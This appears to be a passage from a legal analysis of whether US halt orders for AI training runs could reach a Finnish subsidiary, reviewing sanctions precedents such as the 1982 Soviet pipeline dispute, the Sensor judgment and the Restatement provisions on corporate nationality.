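The white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a self-governing British colony, declared independence in November 1965. Britain began an embargo, and the UN Security Council ordered selective sanctions in 1966 and comprehensive ones in 1968. Other US embargoes of the period covered US-owned organisations wherever they were formed. For Rhodesia, Lowenfeld explains in his report for the Institute of International Law, the United States followed Britain and replaced that wording with a reference to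 organisations formed in Southern Rhodesia or having their principal place of business there. The US rules therefore did not cover American-owned companies in South Africa.

The change mattered because Rhodesia had no oil. Early in 1966 the parent companies of the big oil groups told the British and American governments that they would not supply Rhodesia. The Rhodesian government then set up a purchasing agency, GENTA, which bought fuel from the groups' South African subsidiaries, carried it north by road and rail, and sold it to the groups' Rhodesian companies. Rhodesia ended fuel rationing in 1971, and its consumption of petroleum products almost doubled under sanctions. Mobil told a US Senate subcommittee that its South African subsidiary had broken no American law because it was free to sell non-US oil to anyone. Official inquiries followed in Britain and the United States, but neither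 government changed its rules.

Finland could point out that the United States gave up jurisdiction based on worldwide control in the case where it would have been easiest to defend. Every UN member had a duty to carry out the same embargo, so at least in theory, a US order to a foreign subsidiary should not have contradicted the host state's policy. Because the United States did not claim this jurisdiction then, it is in a poor position to insist on it when the host government disagrees with the order.

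The episode is weaker evidence of custom than it first appears, though. Lowenfeld reports no American statement that the usual wording was unlawful, so the United States may have dropped it for policy reasons. It kept that wording for China and Cuba in the same years. The embargo's failure also supports the American point about evasion, since the oil went through the kind of foreign subsidiary that the usual wording would have covered.

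### Cuba, Iran and European silence

The United States claimed authority over trade with Cuba by US-owned companies abroad, but for many years it usually yielded when the host government wanted the trade to go ahead. Its regulations required these companies to obtain a licence before trading with Cuba, but allowed licences where the host state's law required the trade or its policy favoured it. A Canadian subsidiary received one after Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau intervened, and Argentina won an exception after threatening to nationalise an American-owned company. From 1982 to 1989, according to Herd, the US government granted more than 1,200 of these licences and refused 43. Congress ended most of them in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, which caused widespread protest.

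In 2012 Congress extended the Iran sanctions to US-owned companies abroad. The EU had opposed similar claims of jurisdiction before, but Li found no protest against this one and thinks the reason was political, since European and American policy on Iran had largely converged. When President Trump restored the same rules in 2018 after leaving the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU objected strongly because European companies had begun to invest in Iran again.

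The case of CWT, a travel company formed under Dutch law, is more awkward for Europe. After US persons became its majority owners in 2006, the US Treasury treated it as subject to the Cuban embargo, although most of the business units concerned were outside the United States. CWT settled for almost $6 million in 2014. Li found no protest from the Netherlands or from France, where the company had its global headquarters, even though both governments disagreed with the embargo.

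Silence shows acceptance only if a government was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A US lawyer would say that these silences show acceptance, but the 2012 rule on Iran allowed penalties only against the US parent, so European governments had less to object to. CWT is a better precedent for Washington, because the Treasury acted directly against a European company. Still, no court tested the claim, and a single settlement cannot outweigh repeated European protests in larger disputes.

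Finland is also in a good position to object to US jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries because it has consistently claimed no such power itself. Since 2008, EU sanctions have generally applied to companies formed under the law of a member state, wherever they operate, but not to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Li, the Finnish foreign ministry is among the authorities that interpret the sanctions this way.

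The EU position may not protect a foreign subsidiary that is merely its parent's alter ego, or one that the parent uses to evade the sanctions, and Washington could use this exception. Suppose the US government stopped a training run in Texas and the firm resumed it the following week through a newly formed Finnish company. Finland would find it harder to insist on that company's independence than on that of a subsidiary that had run its own site for years.

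This practice does not show that states generally accept ownership as a ground for regulating foreign companies. It comes mainly from one country, which has often made exceptions, and other governments have opposed it in the most prominent disputes. But European objections have been too irregular to prove conclusively that every such order is unlawful.

### What American lawyers conceded in 1987

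The Restatement (Third) is useful to a host state because it is an American text that concedes part of the American claim. Under section 213, a company has, for purposes of international law, the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. The rule is not limited to diplomatic protection, so on that view the Finnish subsidiary in arrangement B is also Finnish for the purpose of deciding who may regulate it. A US lawyer who accepts section 213 has to find a basis for US jurisdiction other than nationality.

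Section 414 deals directly with foreign branches and subsidiaries. For branches, a state may regulate for limited purposes. For subsidiaries, the starting point is that a state may not ordinarily regulate a company formed under foreign law merely because its own nationals own or control it. The drafters then allowed two exceptions. One covers orders to the parent on such matters as uniform accounting, disclosure to investors and consolidated tax returns, which are a long way from stopping an industrial process. The other covers exceptional cases and allows an order to either the parent or the subsidiary, depending on all the relevant factors, including how far:

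- the regulation is essential to a programme that furthers a major national interest;
- the programme can work effectively only if it also covers foreign subsidiaries; and
- the regulation conflicts, or is likely to conflict, with the law or policy of the state where the subsidiary is established.

The state issuing the order has a heavier burden of justification if it addresses the subsidiary than if it addresses the parent.

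Preventing a catastrophe is a major national interest, but Washington would find it harder to show that a particular halt order is *essential* to a *programme*. An order under a general scheme like the one Amodei proposes, with the same tests for sites in Texas and Finland, would fit the wording much better than an improvised instruction to one company. Washington would also have to explain why it needed to stop the training rather than just forbid the model's release. It might answer that thieves could steal the weights, or that the model could do harm inside the company before its release. If the evidence suggested that the real aim was to bring data centres back to the United States, the safety programme would not justify the order.

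The United States has a strong argument for covering subsidiaries, because firms could otherwise move their most dangerous training runs abroad. Finland has two replies. First, if Chinese companies are training comparable models, covering one more Finnish site may not make the programme effective. Second, if the US parent supplies the code, the staff and the money, Washington could perhaps achieve its purpose without ordering the Finnish company to do anything.

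The likely conflict with the host state counts against the order. In the example, the Finnish government has considered the risk and wants the run to continue. Section 414 refers to policy as well as law, so Finland could rely on its objection even if no Finnish statute required anyone to keep training. But a conflict is only a factor to weigh and does not give the host state a veto.

The exceptional case would be credible if US assessors had found strong evidence of imminent danger and the Finnish authorities had not examined the model. It would be much weaker if the danger were remote and competent Finnish experts had reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. Parekh reads Amodei's proposal as allowing an agency to stop a run without showing imminent danger. On that reading, many halt orders would rest on the weaker case.

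### Reasonableness under section 403

Section 414 depends on a wider test in section 403, which bars a state from exercising jurisdiction unreasonably even where it has a recognised ground for doing so. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists eight factors for judging reasonableness, and several favour Finland. The training run takes place there, the company invested in reliance on Finnish permits and contracts, and both Finland and the EU, which already regulates the most capable general-purpose models, have an interest in deciding the matter themselves. The United States can point to the importance of the regulation, the parent's American nationality and the possible effects of a dangerous model on its own territory. The list assigns no weights to the factors, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about the result.

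Under a further rule, when both states could reasonably regulate but their instructions conflict, each must weigh the other's interest as well as its own, and should give way if the other's is clearly greater. This may not help Finland if Finnish law only *permits* the run, because the company can then obey both countries by stopping. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), the US Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of conflict when it applied American competition law to British insurers that were subject to British regulation. To rely on a conflict of instructions, a host state might have to order the run to continue, or forbid the company to obey the US order.

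A deeper problem with using section 414 against Finland is that section 403 only limits jurisdiction a state already has under section 402. The grounds in section 402 are territory, substantial effects, nationality and threats to security. Section 213 makes the subsidiary Finnish, so the United States cannot rely on nationality. If the order also lacks a basis in effects or security, jurisdiction would have to rest on reasonableness alone, which was meant only to limit it. A European lawyer could fairly argue that section 414 describes an American compromise and is not evidence that other states have accepted a new ground for jurisdiction.

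The drafters argue in their defence that corporate groups do not fit the traditional categories. Li notes that they treated whether a rule addresses the parent or the subsidiary as one relevant circumstance among several. Li agrees with this approach, because otherwise the United States could change a rule's legality by rewording it as an instruction to the parent. This is a serious criticism of relying on incorporation alone, but it could equally be a reason to restrict orders to parents. It does not establish that states have agreed to let the United States command their companies directly.

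### The change in 2018

The American Law Institute revised its treatment of jurisdiction in the *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018. The revised chapters have no counterpart to section 414, so a US lawyer can no longer cite a current section that sets out the exceptional cases in which orders to foreign subsidiaries are allowed. The Institute has not revised section 213, whose rule on corporate nationality still stands.

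Section 407 of the new text permits a state to regulate if there is a "genuine connection" between the state and the subject of the regulation. The connection is usually territory, nationality, security or the universal concern to suppress certain crimes. According to *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021), this leaves room for new kinds of connection, depending on how state practice and legal opinion develop. Washington could argue that complete ownership of a company is a genuine connection in the ordinary sense of the words. But to show that other states accept ownership as a legal ground, it would have to rely on the practice on Cuba and Iran, with all its protests and exceptions.

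The new Restatement also deprives host states of an argument by treating reasonableness as a principle for interpreting American statutes, not as a rule of customary international law. The drafters made this change because they found that states do not generally weigh interests case by case as section 403 required. Ryngaert agrees that reasonableness is not a customary rule. In earlier research he had found only two decisions that supported it as one, one German and one American. The Court of Justice of the European Communities had refused to weigh such interests in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, when it applied European competition law to foreign producers.

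American courts may read an ambiguous statute narrowly out of respect for other countries, and they presume that a statute applies only within US territory unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Neither principle would help Finland contest a halt order if Congress had plainly authorised orders to foreign sites.

Ryngaert thinks reasonableness still has a place in international law. He would derive it from general principles, including non-intervention in another state's affairs, proportionality and the prohibition on abusing a right. Under such a test, a court or arbitrator would weigh the interests of Finland and the company as well as those of the United States. It might also ask whether a shorter pause, long enough for Finnish and American experts to examine the model together, would have served the same purpose.

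## The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The largest confrontation over American orders to European companies began with a crackdown in Poland. By late 1981 the Solidarity movement had about ten million members and wanted a referendum on a non-communist government. On 13 December General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the prime minister, proclaimed martial law. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and looked for a way to punish it without force.

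The Soviet Union was preparing to build a 3,500-mile gas pipeline from northern Siberia to Western Europe. According to Lowenfeld's report for the Institute of International Law, Western European countries were to lend $10 billion to $15 billion for it, which the Soviet Union would repay from gas sales. France, West Germany and others wanted to rely less on the Middle East for energy, and their struggling steel firms wanted the orders. The US government disliked the cheap credit and feared that the Soviet Union would gain power over Europe's energy supply.

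The project depended on American technology for one component, the gas turbines that would drive the compressors pushing gas along the line. The British, Italian and West German firms building the turbines used General Electric designs and rotors. At the end of December the US government banned exports of such equipment from the United States to the Soviet Union. General Electric's rotor shipments stopped, threatening the project with a delay that Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, calls serious but not fatal.

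On 4 January 1982 the foreign ministers of the European Community's ten member states noted the American measures and promised to consult closely with Washington. They adopted no similar sanctions, but they also did not accuse the United States of breaking international law. A state may generally decide what leaves its own territory, so their disagreement at this stage was political rather than legal.

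### The extension of 22 June

The December controls had gaps. John Brown in Scotland and Nuovo Pignone in Italy already had some General Electric rotors in stock, and the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique held a licence to make more. On 18 June Reagan announced that he would extend the controls abroad, and the Commerce Department's new regulations took effect on 22 June. Besides the re-export of American goods, they restricted sales to the Soviet Union by:

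- foreign subsidiaries of American companies, even if their goods contained nothing American;
- foreign companies that paid royalties for American technology, even if they had received it years earlier; and
- foreign companies that had promised in a contract to follow US export rules.

A company that disobeyed could lose its "export privileges", which would bar it from any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. The Commerce Department expected the rules to affect about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries.

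This time the Europeans objected on legal grounds within days, and on 23 June their foreign ministers declared the extension contrary to international law. The contrast with January is useful evidence for a host state, because the American aim had not changed but Washington now claimed authority over companies in Europe. But the extension also threatened much more European business, so the legal objection was partly commercial in motive.

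### The European Communities' comments

In August the European Communities sent Washington legal comments, which included the argument from *Barcelona Traction* discussed earlier. They first argued from territory that every state has the right to organise its own economy, and that the regulations controlled what companies in Europe could do there. They accepted that one state's authority over its nationals can sometimes overlap with another's authority over its territory, but denied that this was such a case, because the United States was trying to "impose its corporate nationality" on companies formed and registered in Europe. A European company might now need permission from Washington to export goods made in Europe with European technology.

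The Communities had their own trade policy towards the Soviet Union. They complained that the regulations "pressed into service" European companies to carry out American trade policy, and so replaced European public policy with that of the United States. Finland could make the same complaint about a halt order that replaced its own judgement of an AI risk. This argument has the advantage of not depending on a test of corporate nationality. But it would also count against orders to an American company's foreign branches, which can override local policy too, and the EU's own sanctions reach foreign branches.

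Some European firms had promised in contracts to obey US export rules. The European Communities argued that a private agreement could not give the United States jurisdiction that international law denied it. Nor could a company sign away its own government's right to object. The US government's lawyers partly agreed. In a memorandum now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Sanctions* folder, Sherman Unger of the Commerce Department and Davis Robinson of the State Department wrote that Alsthom would breach its agreement with General Electric if it violated valid controls, but that "this contract clause does not make the controls valid". An American AI firm could likewise require a Finnish operator by contract to obey US halt orders. The operator might then owe damages for disobeying, but Finland could still dispute the order.

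The Communities also asked how the United States would react if the positions were reversed. They pointed out that American law forbids US companies to join certain foreign boycotts, and that an American court would refuse to enforce a foreign export ban against a US subsidiary. The comparison is fair but awkward for the Communities because, as Perlow notes, the anti-boycott law also covers foreign subsidiaries that American companies control, and so asserted a similar authority over companies abroad.

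Finally, the Communities argued that Washington had failed to balance the interests involved. They cited American authorities, including the *Restatement (Second)* of 1965 and *Timberlane v Bank of America*, in which a US appeals court had called for judges to weigh factors such as the parties' nationality and any conflict with another country's policy. US courts might have no power to review the substance of the regulations, so the Communities wanted the government to weigh these interests when it wrote them. In their view it had neglected Europe's interest in regulating its own trade, the European location of most of the conduct, and the companies' ties to Europe and justified expectations. The companies had signed their contracts when no American restriction applied, and Washington offered no compensation. By contrast, its earlier embargoes on Iran during the hostage crisis and on grain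 for the Soviet Union had allowed sellers to complete existing contracts.

A host state should not rely too heavily on the balancing argument. The Communities were using American doctrine to persuade American officials, and six years later, in *Wood Pulp*, their own Court of Justice declined to weigh foreign interests. The point about existing contracts would be more useful to Finland, because a halt order would also interrupt work that was lawful when it began.

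The European Communities briefly considered and rejected security, effects on US territory and the American origin of goods as alternative grounds for US jurisdiction. They asked Washington to withdraw the regulations.

### The British and French counter-orders

Britain acted under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid businesses in the country to obey damaging foreign measures. On 30 June Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, made an order bringing the American regulations under the Act. On 2 August he directed John Brown Engineering, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF not to comply with the regulations. All four had signed their contracts before the embargo.

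Cockfield told the House of Lords that the embargo was "repugnant in international law", according to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates. He also argued that many jobs were at risk (an opposition speaker put the number at about 3,000) and that it was unfair for the United States to keep selling grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to give up the pipeline. He said he had limited the directions to a few companies to avoid escalating the dispute. The government later issued similar directions to Andrew Corporation and Walter Kidde on 10 September and to Seaco Sales and Services on 2 November, according to a list in Hansard (1987).

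Both parliamentary records show that the August directions only prohibited compliance with the American controls, although Lowenfeld describes them as orders to deliver turbines. A British direction barred a company from stopping work on Washington's orders but did not otherwise oblige it to deliver.

France went further. On 22 July the prime minister's office declared that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts. Dresser France had the earliest delivery date, and on 23 August the minister of research and industry requisitioned its services, ordering it to finish and deliver its compressors under threat of criminal penalties. Three days later, workers under close police supervision loaded three of the 21 compressors onto the *Borodine*, a Soviet ship bound for Riga.

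West Germany and Italy supported their companies but apparently gave them no orders. The companies were not always eager to defy Washington. According to an American diplomatic cable in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, the West German turbine maker AEG wanted to consult the economics minister, and perhaps the chancellor, before deciding whether to export. It feared that a quarrel with General Electric would endanger all their joint turbine production, which was worth much more than the pipeline equipment. A host government that wants a company to resist an American order may therefore have to give it some legal or political cover.

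The US government punished each firm soon after its equipment left. The government applied for an order against Dresser France two hours after the *Borodine* sailed and obtained it the same day. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) lists the orders that followed.

| Company | Link to the United States | What it shipped | Denial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | American parent and licensed technology | Three compressors | 26 August |
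| Creusot-Loire (France) | No American parent; buyer of Dresser's compressors | Part in the same shipment | 26 August |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | General Electric rotors | Two turbines | 4 September |
| John Brown (Britain) | General Electric rotors | Six turbines | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | General Electric licence | Two turbines | 5 October |
| Mannesmann (West Germany) | No American parent; exporter of AEG-Kanis's turbines | The same two turbines | 5 October |

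According to Perlow, the contracts were worth $104 million to John Brown, $700 million to Nuovo Pignone and 650 million marks to AEG-Kanis, which was to supply 47 turbines. In September the administration limited the penalties to oil and gas equipment, partly because a total ban could have ruined John Brown and embarrassed Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of Reagan. Even so, the US commerce secretary estimated that the orders would cost four of the European firms $75 million to $600 million each in sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million.

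Only one of the six companies, Dresser France, was an American subsidiary. Much of the European anger concerned firms whose only link to the United States was a licence or a component, which was a weaker basis for jurisdiction than ownership. Lowenfeld observes that mixing the two kinds of firm made the Communities' case more persuasive. It also makes the dispute a less clear precedent for arrangement B, where the US firm wholly owns the Finnish company.

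### Dresser's challenge and the American defence

Dresser Industries of Dallas owned a Liechtenstein company that owned almost all of Dresser France. The American parent and the French subsidiary sued together in Washington on 23 August, the day of the French requisition. Judge Thomas Flannery refused them a temporary order the next day. After the shipment they returned to court and lost again. In *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that they had not shown strong prospects of success and could still get a hearing within the Commerce Department. She thought an injunction could seriously harm American foreign policy, but she told the department to hold the hearing by 17 September.

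After the hearing, an assistant secretary of commerce upheld the penalty on 1 November. He declined to consider whether the regulations breached international law because he thought the question was outside his authority. Three days later Judge Flannery refused a preliminary injunction. According to Lowenfeld, the judge had some doubt about the lawfulness of the penalty but would not take away one of the president's means of influencing Moscow. The government then withdrew the controls, which ended the case before any American court had ruled on jurisdiction. A host state that hopes a US court will settle its objection to a halt order should expect the same caution.

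The US government had a better case on ownership than the outcome suggests. Appleton reports that it asked the court to look at "the realities of actual control". The president of the Dresser Compressor Group, a division of the American parent's business, had testified that he had the authority to order Dresser France to obey or disobey the French requisition, and he had chosen to disregard the American controls. The government could therefore argue that the decision was made inside an American corporate group, and that Dresser France's separate registration should not exempt that decision from US control. It also accused Dresser of bad faith, alleging that the company had encouraged France to issue the requisition and had not shown that it tried to avoid complying.

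These arguments would matter in a case over a halt order, because emails could easily show that executives in California decide what a Finnish subsidiary trains. But French criminal law still applied to Dresser France, even though its parent company controlled it. If an executive in Dallas told the French managers to stop, France could prosecute them for obeying.

American legal opinion also gave the government some support at the time. A 1981 draft of the *Restatement (Third)* would have recognised US jurisdiction over foreign companies that Americans substantially owned or controlled, as long as its exercise was reasonable. Perlow thought the pipeline rules failed even that test, because they served a purpose less pressing than national security and the host states strongly opposed them. In 1987, section 414 of the final text instead started from a presumption against such jurisdiction.

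The treaties gave Washington less support. On 15 June 1982, three days before Reagan announced the extension, the Supreme Court applied the Japanese treaty's incorporation test in *Sumitomo*. A note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), points out that the US treaty with France had a similar clause, which treated companies formed under French law as French. Dresser France was a French company on the reasoning in *Sumitomo*, at least for the purposes of the treaty.

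In their confidential memorandum, the administration lawyers Unger and Robinson concluded that the president's statutory powers clearly covered the control of foreign subsidiaries and that a case could be made for it under international law. They conceded that "the issue is not free from doubt", because host countries usually regard such subsidiaries as created by their own law. They were less confident about the rules for licensees and could not say whether these were valid even under American law. A confidential memorandum does not bind a government, but this one suggests that Washington's lawyers saw the claim over subsidiaries as arguable rather than settled.

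### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court ruled on the question that the American courts avoided. Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles (CEP), a French company, ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, with spare parts from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. The delivery terms named the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the two companies discussed the order for several weeks before Sensor said it could not deliver because, as the subsidiary of an American corporation, it had to respect the June embargo.

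In urgent proceedings, CEP asked the District Court in The Hague to order Sensor to deliver. Because Sensor's defence depended on its American ownership, the judgment of 17 September 1982 is a much closer precedent for arrangement B than the disputes over General Electric's licensees.

The court first had to decide which country's law governed the sale. It turned to a 1980 European treaty on contract law that was not yet in force. Under that treaty, the law of the seller's country normally governs a sale, so Dutch law applied. An American prohibition had no automatic force under Dutch law. But Dutch courts could sometimes give priority to another country's mandatory rules, and Sensor needed the court to do so here.

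The judge therefore examined whether the United States had jurisdiction over Sensor. The headnote in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992) shows that the court treated jurisdiction over conduct abroad as prohibited unless an exception applied. This reverses the approach in *Lotus*, which would have required the Netherlands to find a rule against the American claim. The judge considered three exceptions.

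The judge rejected the nationality principle as a basis for US jurisdiction because Sensor was organised under Dutch law and did business in the Netherlands, whoever owned its shares. The judge also relied on the 1956 friendship treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, under which a company formed under Dutch law counts as Dutch. The United States had therefore accepted by treaty a status that its regulations ignored. An American lawyer could reply that the treaty's definition only settles who enjoys rights under the treaty and leaves open whether control of a company is a separate ground for jurisdiction. The judgment does not fully answer this argument, but the court did extend the incorporation test from diplomatic protection to regulation, as the Communities had wanted.

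The judge also rejected the protective principle. Appleton reads the judgment as limiting the principle to threats to a state's security or creditworthiness, which excluded the foreign policy aims behind the embargo. On the effects doctrine, the judge could not see how exports from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful consequences in the United States.

That left the Dutch rule that sometimes gives priority to foreign mandatory provisions. The rule required a sufficient connection between the contract and the foreign country, and the judge found no such connection to the United States in a sale by a Dutch company to a French one for delivery to the Soviet Union. The American order therefore did not excuse Sensor from performing the contract, and the court ordered it to do so.

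Sensor is the best court decision a host state could cite against American orders to subsidiaries, but it carries limited weight. A single trial judge decided it provisionally, in urgent proceedings to which the United States was not a party. Its reasoning on the contract would also be harder to apply to a training run, because a Finnish subsidiary that trains a model for its Californian parent, using the parent's code, has a much closer connection with the United States than Sensor's sale did.

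### Why the controls ended

Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, and the Commerce Department revoked the penalties. He presented this as the result of a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to limit credit to the Soviet Union and to sign no new gas contracts while they studied alternatives. Three hours later the French foreign ministry declared that France was not a party to the agreement. France had insisted that the controls were illegal and that Washington should drop them without getting anything in return. In Perlow's view, Reagan needed a concession to save face.

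The United States retreated from the controls mainly for political reasons. Lowenfeld recounts that the new secretary of state, George Shultz, found that allied governments raised the pipeline first, whatever he had come to discuss. Attention had moved from repression in Poland to a quarrel among Western democracies. American business also objected. In July the head of the US Chamber of Commerce had written to the White House to question the use of unexpected new controls for foreign policy purposes, according to Hardt (1982), and both houses of Congress considered resolutions for repeal. In November, the death of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the release of Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, made it easier for the United States to lift the controls.

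European legal measures helped make the controls fail in practice. Because of the British directions and the French requisition, companies in those countries could not safely obey Washington, and under the Dutch judgment, obeying was no excuse for breaking a contract. The shared legal objection also let ten governments with different interests take the same position. But the United States did not concede the principle, and nobody forced it to. The episode is therefore strong evidence that European states rejected the American claim, but weak evidence that the United States accepted their view.

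### How a halt order would differ

The most obvious difference between the 1982 controls and a halt order is their purpose. The United States imposed the 1982 controls to punish the Soviet Union for events in Poland, and few people thought that compressors in Siberia endangered Americans. Washington would justify a halt order as preventing a danger that could reach the United States. It could also avoid the complaint about grain by applying the same rules to training runs in the United States.

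In 1982 most of the companies wanted to deliver because they had signed profitable contracts, so governments only had to protect them from the consequences of doing so. The parent in arrangement B, however, might agree with the halt, or at least prefer to obey it. Finland could then forbid the subsidiary to comply, as Britain did, but the parent could find a commercial reason to stop. An order to continue, on the French model, would also be harder to carry out. French police could watch over the loading of finished compressors in a day, but a training run may need weeks of work by engineers in California, outside Finland's reach.

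A case like *Sensor* also needs a plaintiff who was promised goods or work. CEP could sue for delivery because it had bought the geophones. If a wholly owned subsidiary trains models only for its parent, there may be no outsider with a right to demand that the run continue. In arrangement C, the Finnish investors might sue if the US partner abandoned work it had promised to do, and a Finnish court would then have to decide whether the American order excused the partner.

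## Orders addressed to the US parent company

The US government could avoid most of the argument about the Finnish subsidiary's nationality by addressing its order only to the Delaware parent. In arrangement B, it would order the parent to make the subsidiary stop the training run, and would fine the parent if the run continued. The parent is plainly a US national and is on US territory.

The argument that this is ordinary regulation is strong. The order requires executives in California to do things there, such as passing a shareholder resolution or cutting a budget. Finland would have no legal complaint if they did the same for commercial reasons, such as a disappointing model. Governments already require parent companies to include foreign subsidiaries in their accounts and tax returns. The argument also has some support in the 2012 Iran rule, which penalised only US parents, and in the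 *Restatement (Third)*, which required less justification when an order went to the parent.

The objection is that the US government is regulating the Finnish company by using the parent to pass on the order, since it wants the shareholder resolution only as a way to stop machines in Finland.

How persuasive this is depends on the order's wording. If the order requires the parent to use all its votes and powers, the parent has obeyed once it has done so, even if the Finnish directors refuse to stop the run. If the order requires the parent to *ensure* that the run stops, the parent is penalized for what another company does in Finland, which is very close to an order to the subsidiary.

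### Bos, Peters and the meaning of "extraterritorial"

The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and judges, worked on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they are some evidence of what specialists from different countries can agree on.

Maarten Bos, a Dutch lawyer, wrote a report on extraterritorial jurisdiction for the Institute of International Law. He drew heavily on a 1984 study by another Dutch lawyer, Paul Peters, but disagreed with him about parent companies. According to the report, Peters considered a state's action extraterritorial only when it ordered a non-resident subsidiary to operate abroad in a specific manner. Bos thought extraterritoriality began earlier, when a state tried to influence what a resident company did in a foreign market. He cited American and British rules of the 1960s that made parent companies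 bring home their foreign subsidiaries' profits. Those rules were addressed to residents, but more often than not they conflicted with local law abroad.

Peters's position helps Washington less than it may seem to, because a halt order concerns a particular training run at a particular site and so requires a subsidiary to operate in a specific manner. Bos's short account of Peters does not settle whether an order sent through the parent counts as an order to the subsidiary.

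Bos ranked orders by how extraterritorial they were. An order to a resident to perform isolated acts abroad ranked near the bottom, continuing control of a resident's conduct abroad ranked higher, and a direct order to a person living abroad ranked higher still. On this scale, ordering the US parent to end one training run in Finland is milder than ordering it to get US approval for every future run there. A host state would have good reason to resist the second order more strongly, because it would make a US agency a permanent regulator of the site.

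Bos thought an extraterritorial order could be lawful. His final draft allowed a state to regulate its own companies and, through them, their "effectively controlled subsidiaries", but required the state to justify its claim, act reasonably and balance the interests of the states concerned.

If two states gave contradictory orders, the draft preferred the state with the closest territorial link to the person who received them. The subsidiary's closest link is with Finland, but the parent's is with the United States, so the United States could strengthen its position by addressing its order to the parent. Finland would reply that the rule applies only when both orders go to the same person, and that Finland gave its order to the subsidiary.

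Bos reported that most of his study group broadly supported the draft, but the full Institute of International Law adopted no resolution on it at its 1993 meeting in Milan. According to the Institute's *Yearbook, Vol. 65, Part II* (1994), the debate showed that public and private international lawyers used different criteria, and the work passed to another member, François Rigaux. Finland and the United States could each cite the draft, but not as settled law.

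### The resolution of 1995

The Institute did reach agreement in its parallel work on corporate groups, which Andreas Lowenfeld led. He avoided the word "extraterritorial" because he found it loaded, and because a rule addressed to the parent is, at least in the first instance, "intraterritorial". But he accepted that such rules could have effects abroad, and distinguished them by their effect on the host state.

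A rule requiring uniform accounting burdens the company but does not affect the host state's interests. A rule that makes subsidiaries send home part of their income creates a potential conflict, because it may contradict local law. The conflict is actual if a parent must tell its subsidiary to abandon a contract that the host state's law or policy requires it to perform. A halt order might begin as a potential conflict and become an actual one if the Finnish government decided that the training run should continue.

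Lowenfeld thought the 1982 pipeline controls were untenable because Washington had tried to impose a foreign policy decision on states that had considered the same facts and reached a different conclusion. Finland could cite this argument, but it would be less convincing if the US decision rested on test results that the firm had shown only to Washington, because Finland would not have considered the same facts.

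His draft of December 1992 let a state regulate foreign subsidiaries through a parent only if the rule belonged to a general programme and did not conflict with the law of the state where the subsidiary was established. The English lawyer Lawrence Collins objected that this probably protected the subsidiary's state too much. According to the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Volume 66, Part II* (1996), he told the Lisbon session of 1995 that a state could impose such rules despite a conflict, provided the consequences were not unreasonable. He thought a text that implied otherwise did not conform to international law.

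Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the International Court of Justice, suggested that the regulating state should only *seek to avoid* conflict. Lowenfeld accepted this, and the paragraph passed with two abstentions. Two British lawyers had moved the text towards the American position, although their government had opposed the pipeline controls.

The next paragraph of the Institute of International Law's *Obligations of Multinational Enterprises and their Member Companies* (1995) gives the host state some support. It requires each state to weigh the other's interests when their regulations conflict. If the states cannot accommodate each other, the greatest weight generally goes to the law of the state where the activity takes place, or where the company carrying it out was incorporated or established. Ten members abstained on this paragraph, many more than on the previous one, but the meeting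 approved the whole resolution unanimously.

In arrangement B the subsidiary was formed in Finland and operates there, so the second paragraph favours Finland. If a Dutch subsidiary owned the Finnish site, there would also be a case for giving weight to Dutch law. Members asked Lowenfeld which of two such states took priority, and he replied that he had not considered a three-way conflict and thought one unlikely.

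The resolution suggests that Washington may address the parent, but that Finnish law should generally prevail if the two countries' rules truly conflict. That priority applies to conflicting *regulations*, so Finland would need more than a minister's statement. The word "generally" also leaves Washington room to argue that an imminent catastrophe is an exception.

It is unclear whether states accept even this much as law. In 1984, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted an approach of moderation and restraint towards conflicting requirements. Lowenfeld recorded that delegates disagreed about whether international law required this restraint or left it to political discretion. The resolution is not fully independent of American thinking either, since Lowenfeld had also helped to write the *Restatement (Third)*.

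### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

In the mid-1960s, the US parent of Fruehauf-France obeyed Washington in a dispute over trailers, and the subsidiary's local managers objected. The French truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers, semi-trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Because American shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held the majority of Fruehauf-France, the US embargo on China covered the French company.

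The US Treasury told the Detroit group to have the contract stopped, and the group's international arm passed the instruction to France. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to cancel voluntarily, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. The American directors also had a personal reason to obey because, as Bos noted, the embargo law exposed them to punishment along with the parent and the subsidiary.

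Raoul Massardy, who ran Fruehauf-France, eventually resigned. He and the other French directors, a minority on the board, took the dispute to a French commercial court. The American side argued that the court had no jurisdiction to interfere in the company's management to uphold a minority's position.

The court took into account that Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf-France's exports and that damages for cancelling the contract could exceed five million francs. It also considered the more than 600 French employees who would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. The court put a temporary administrator in charge, and he went ahead with the contract.

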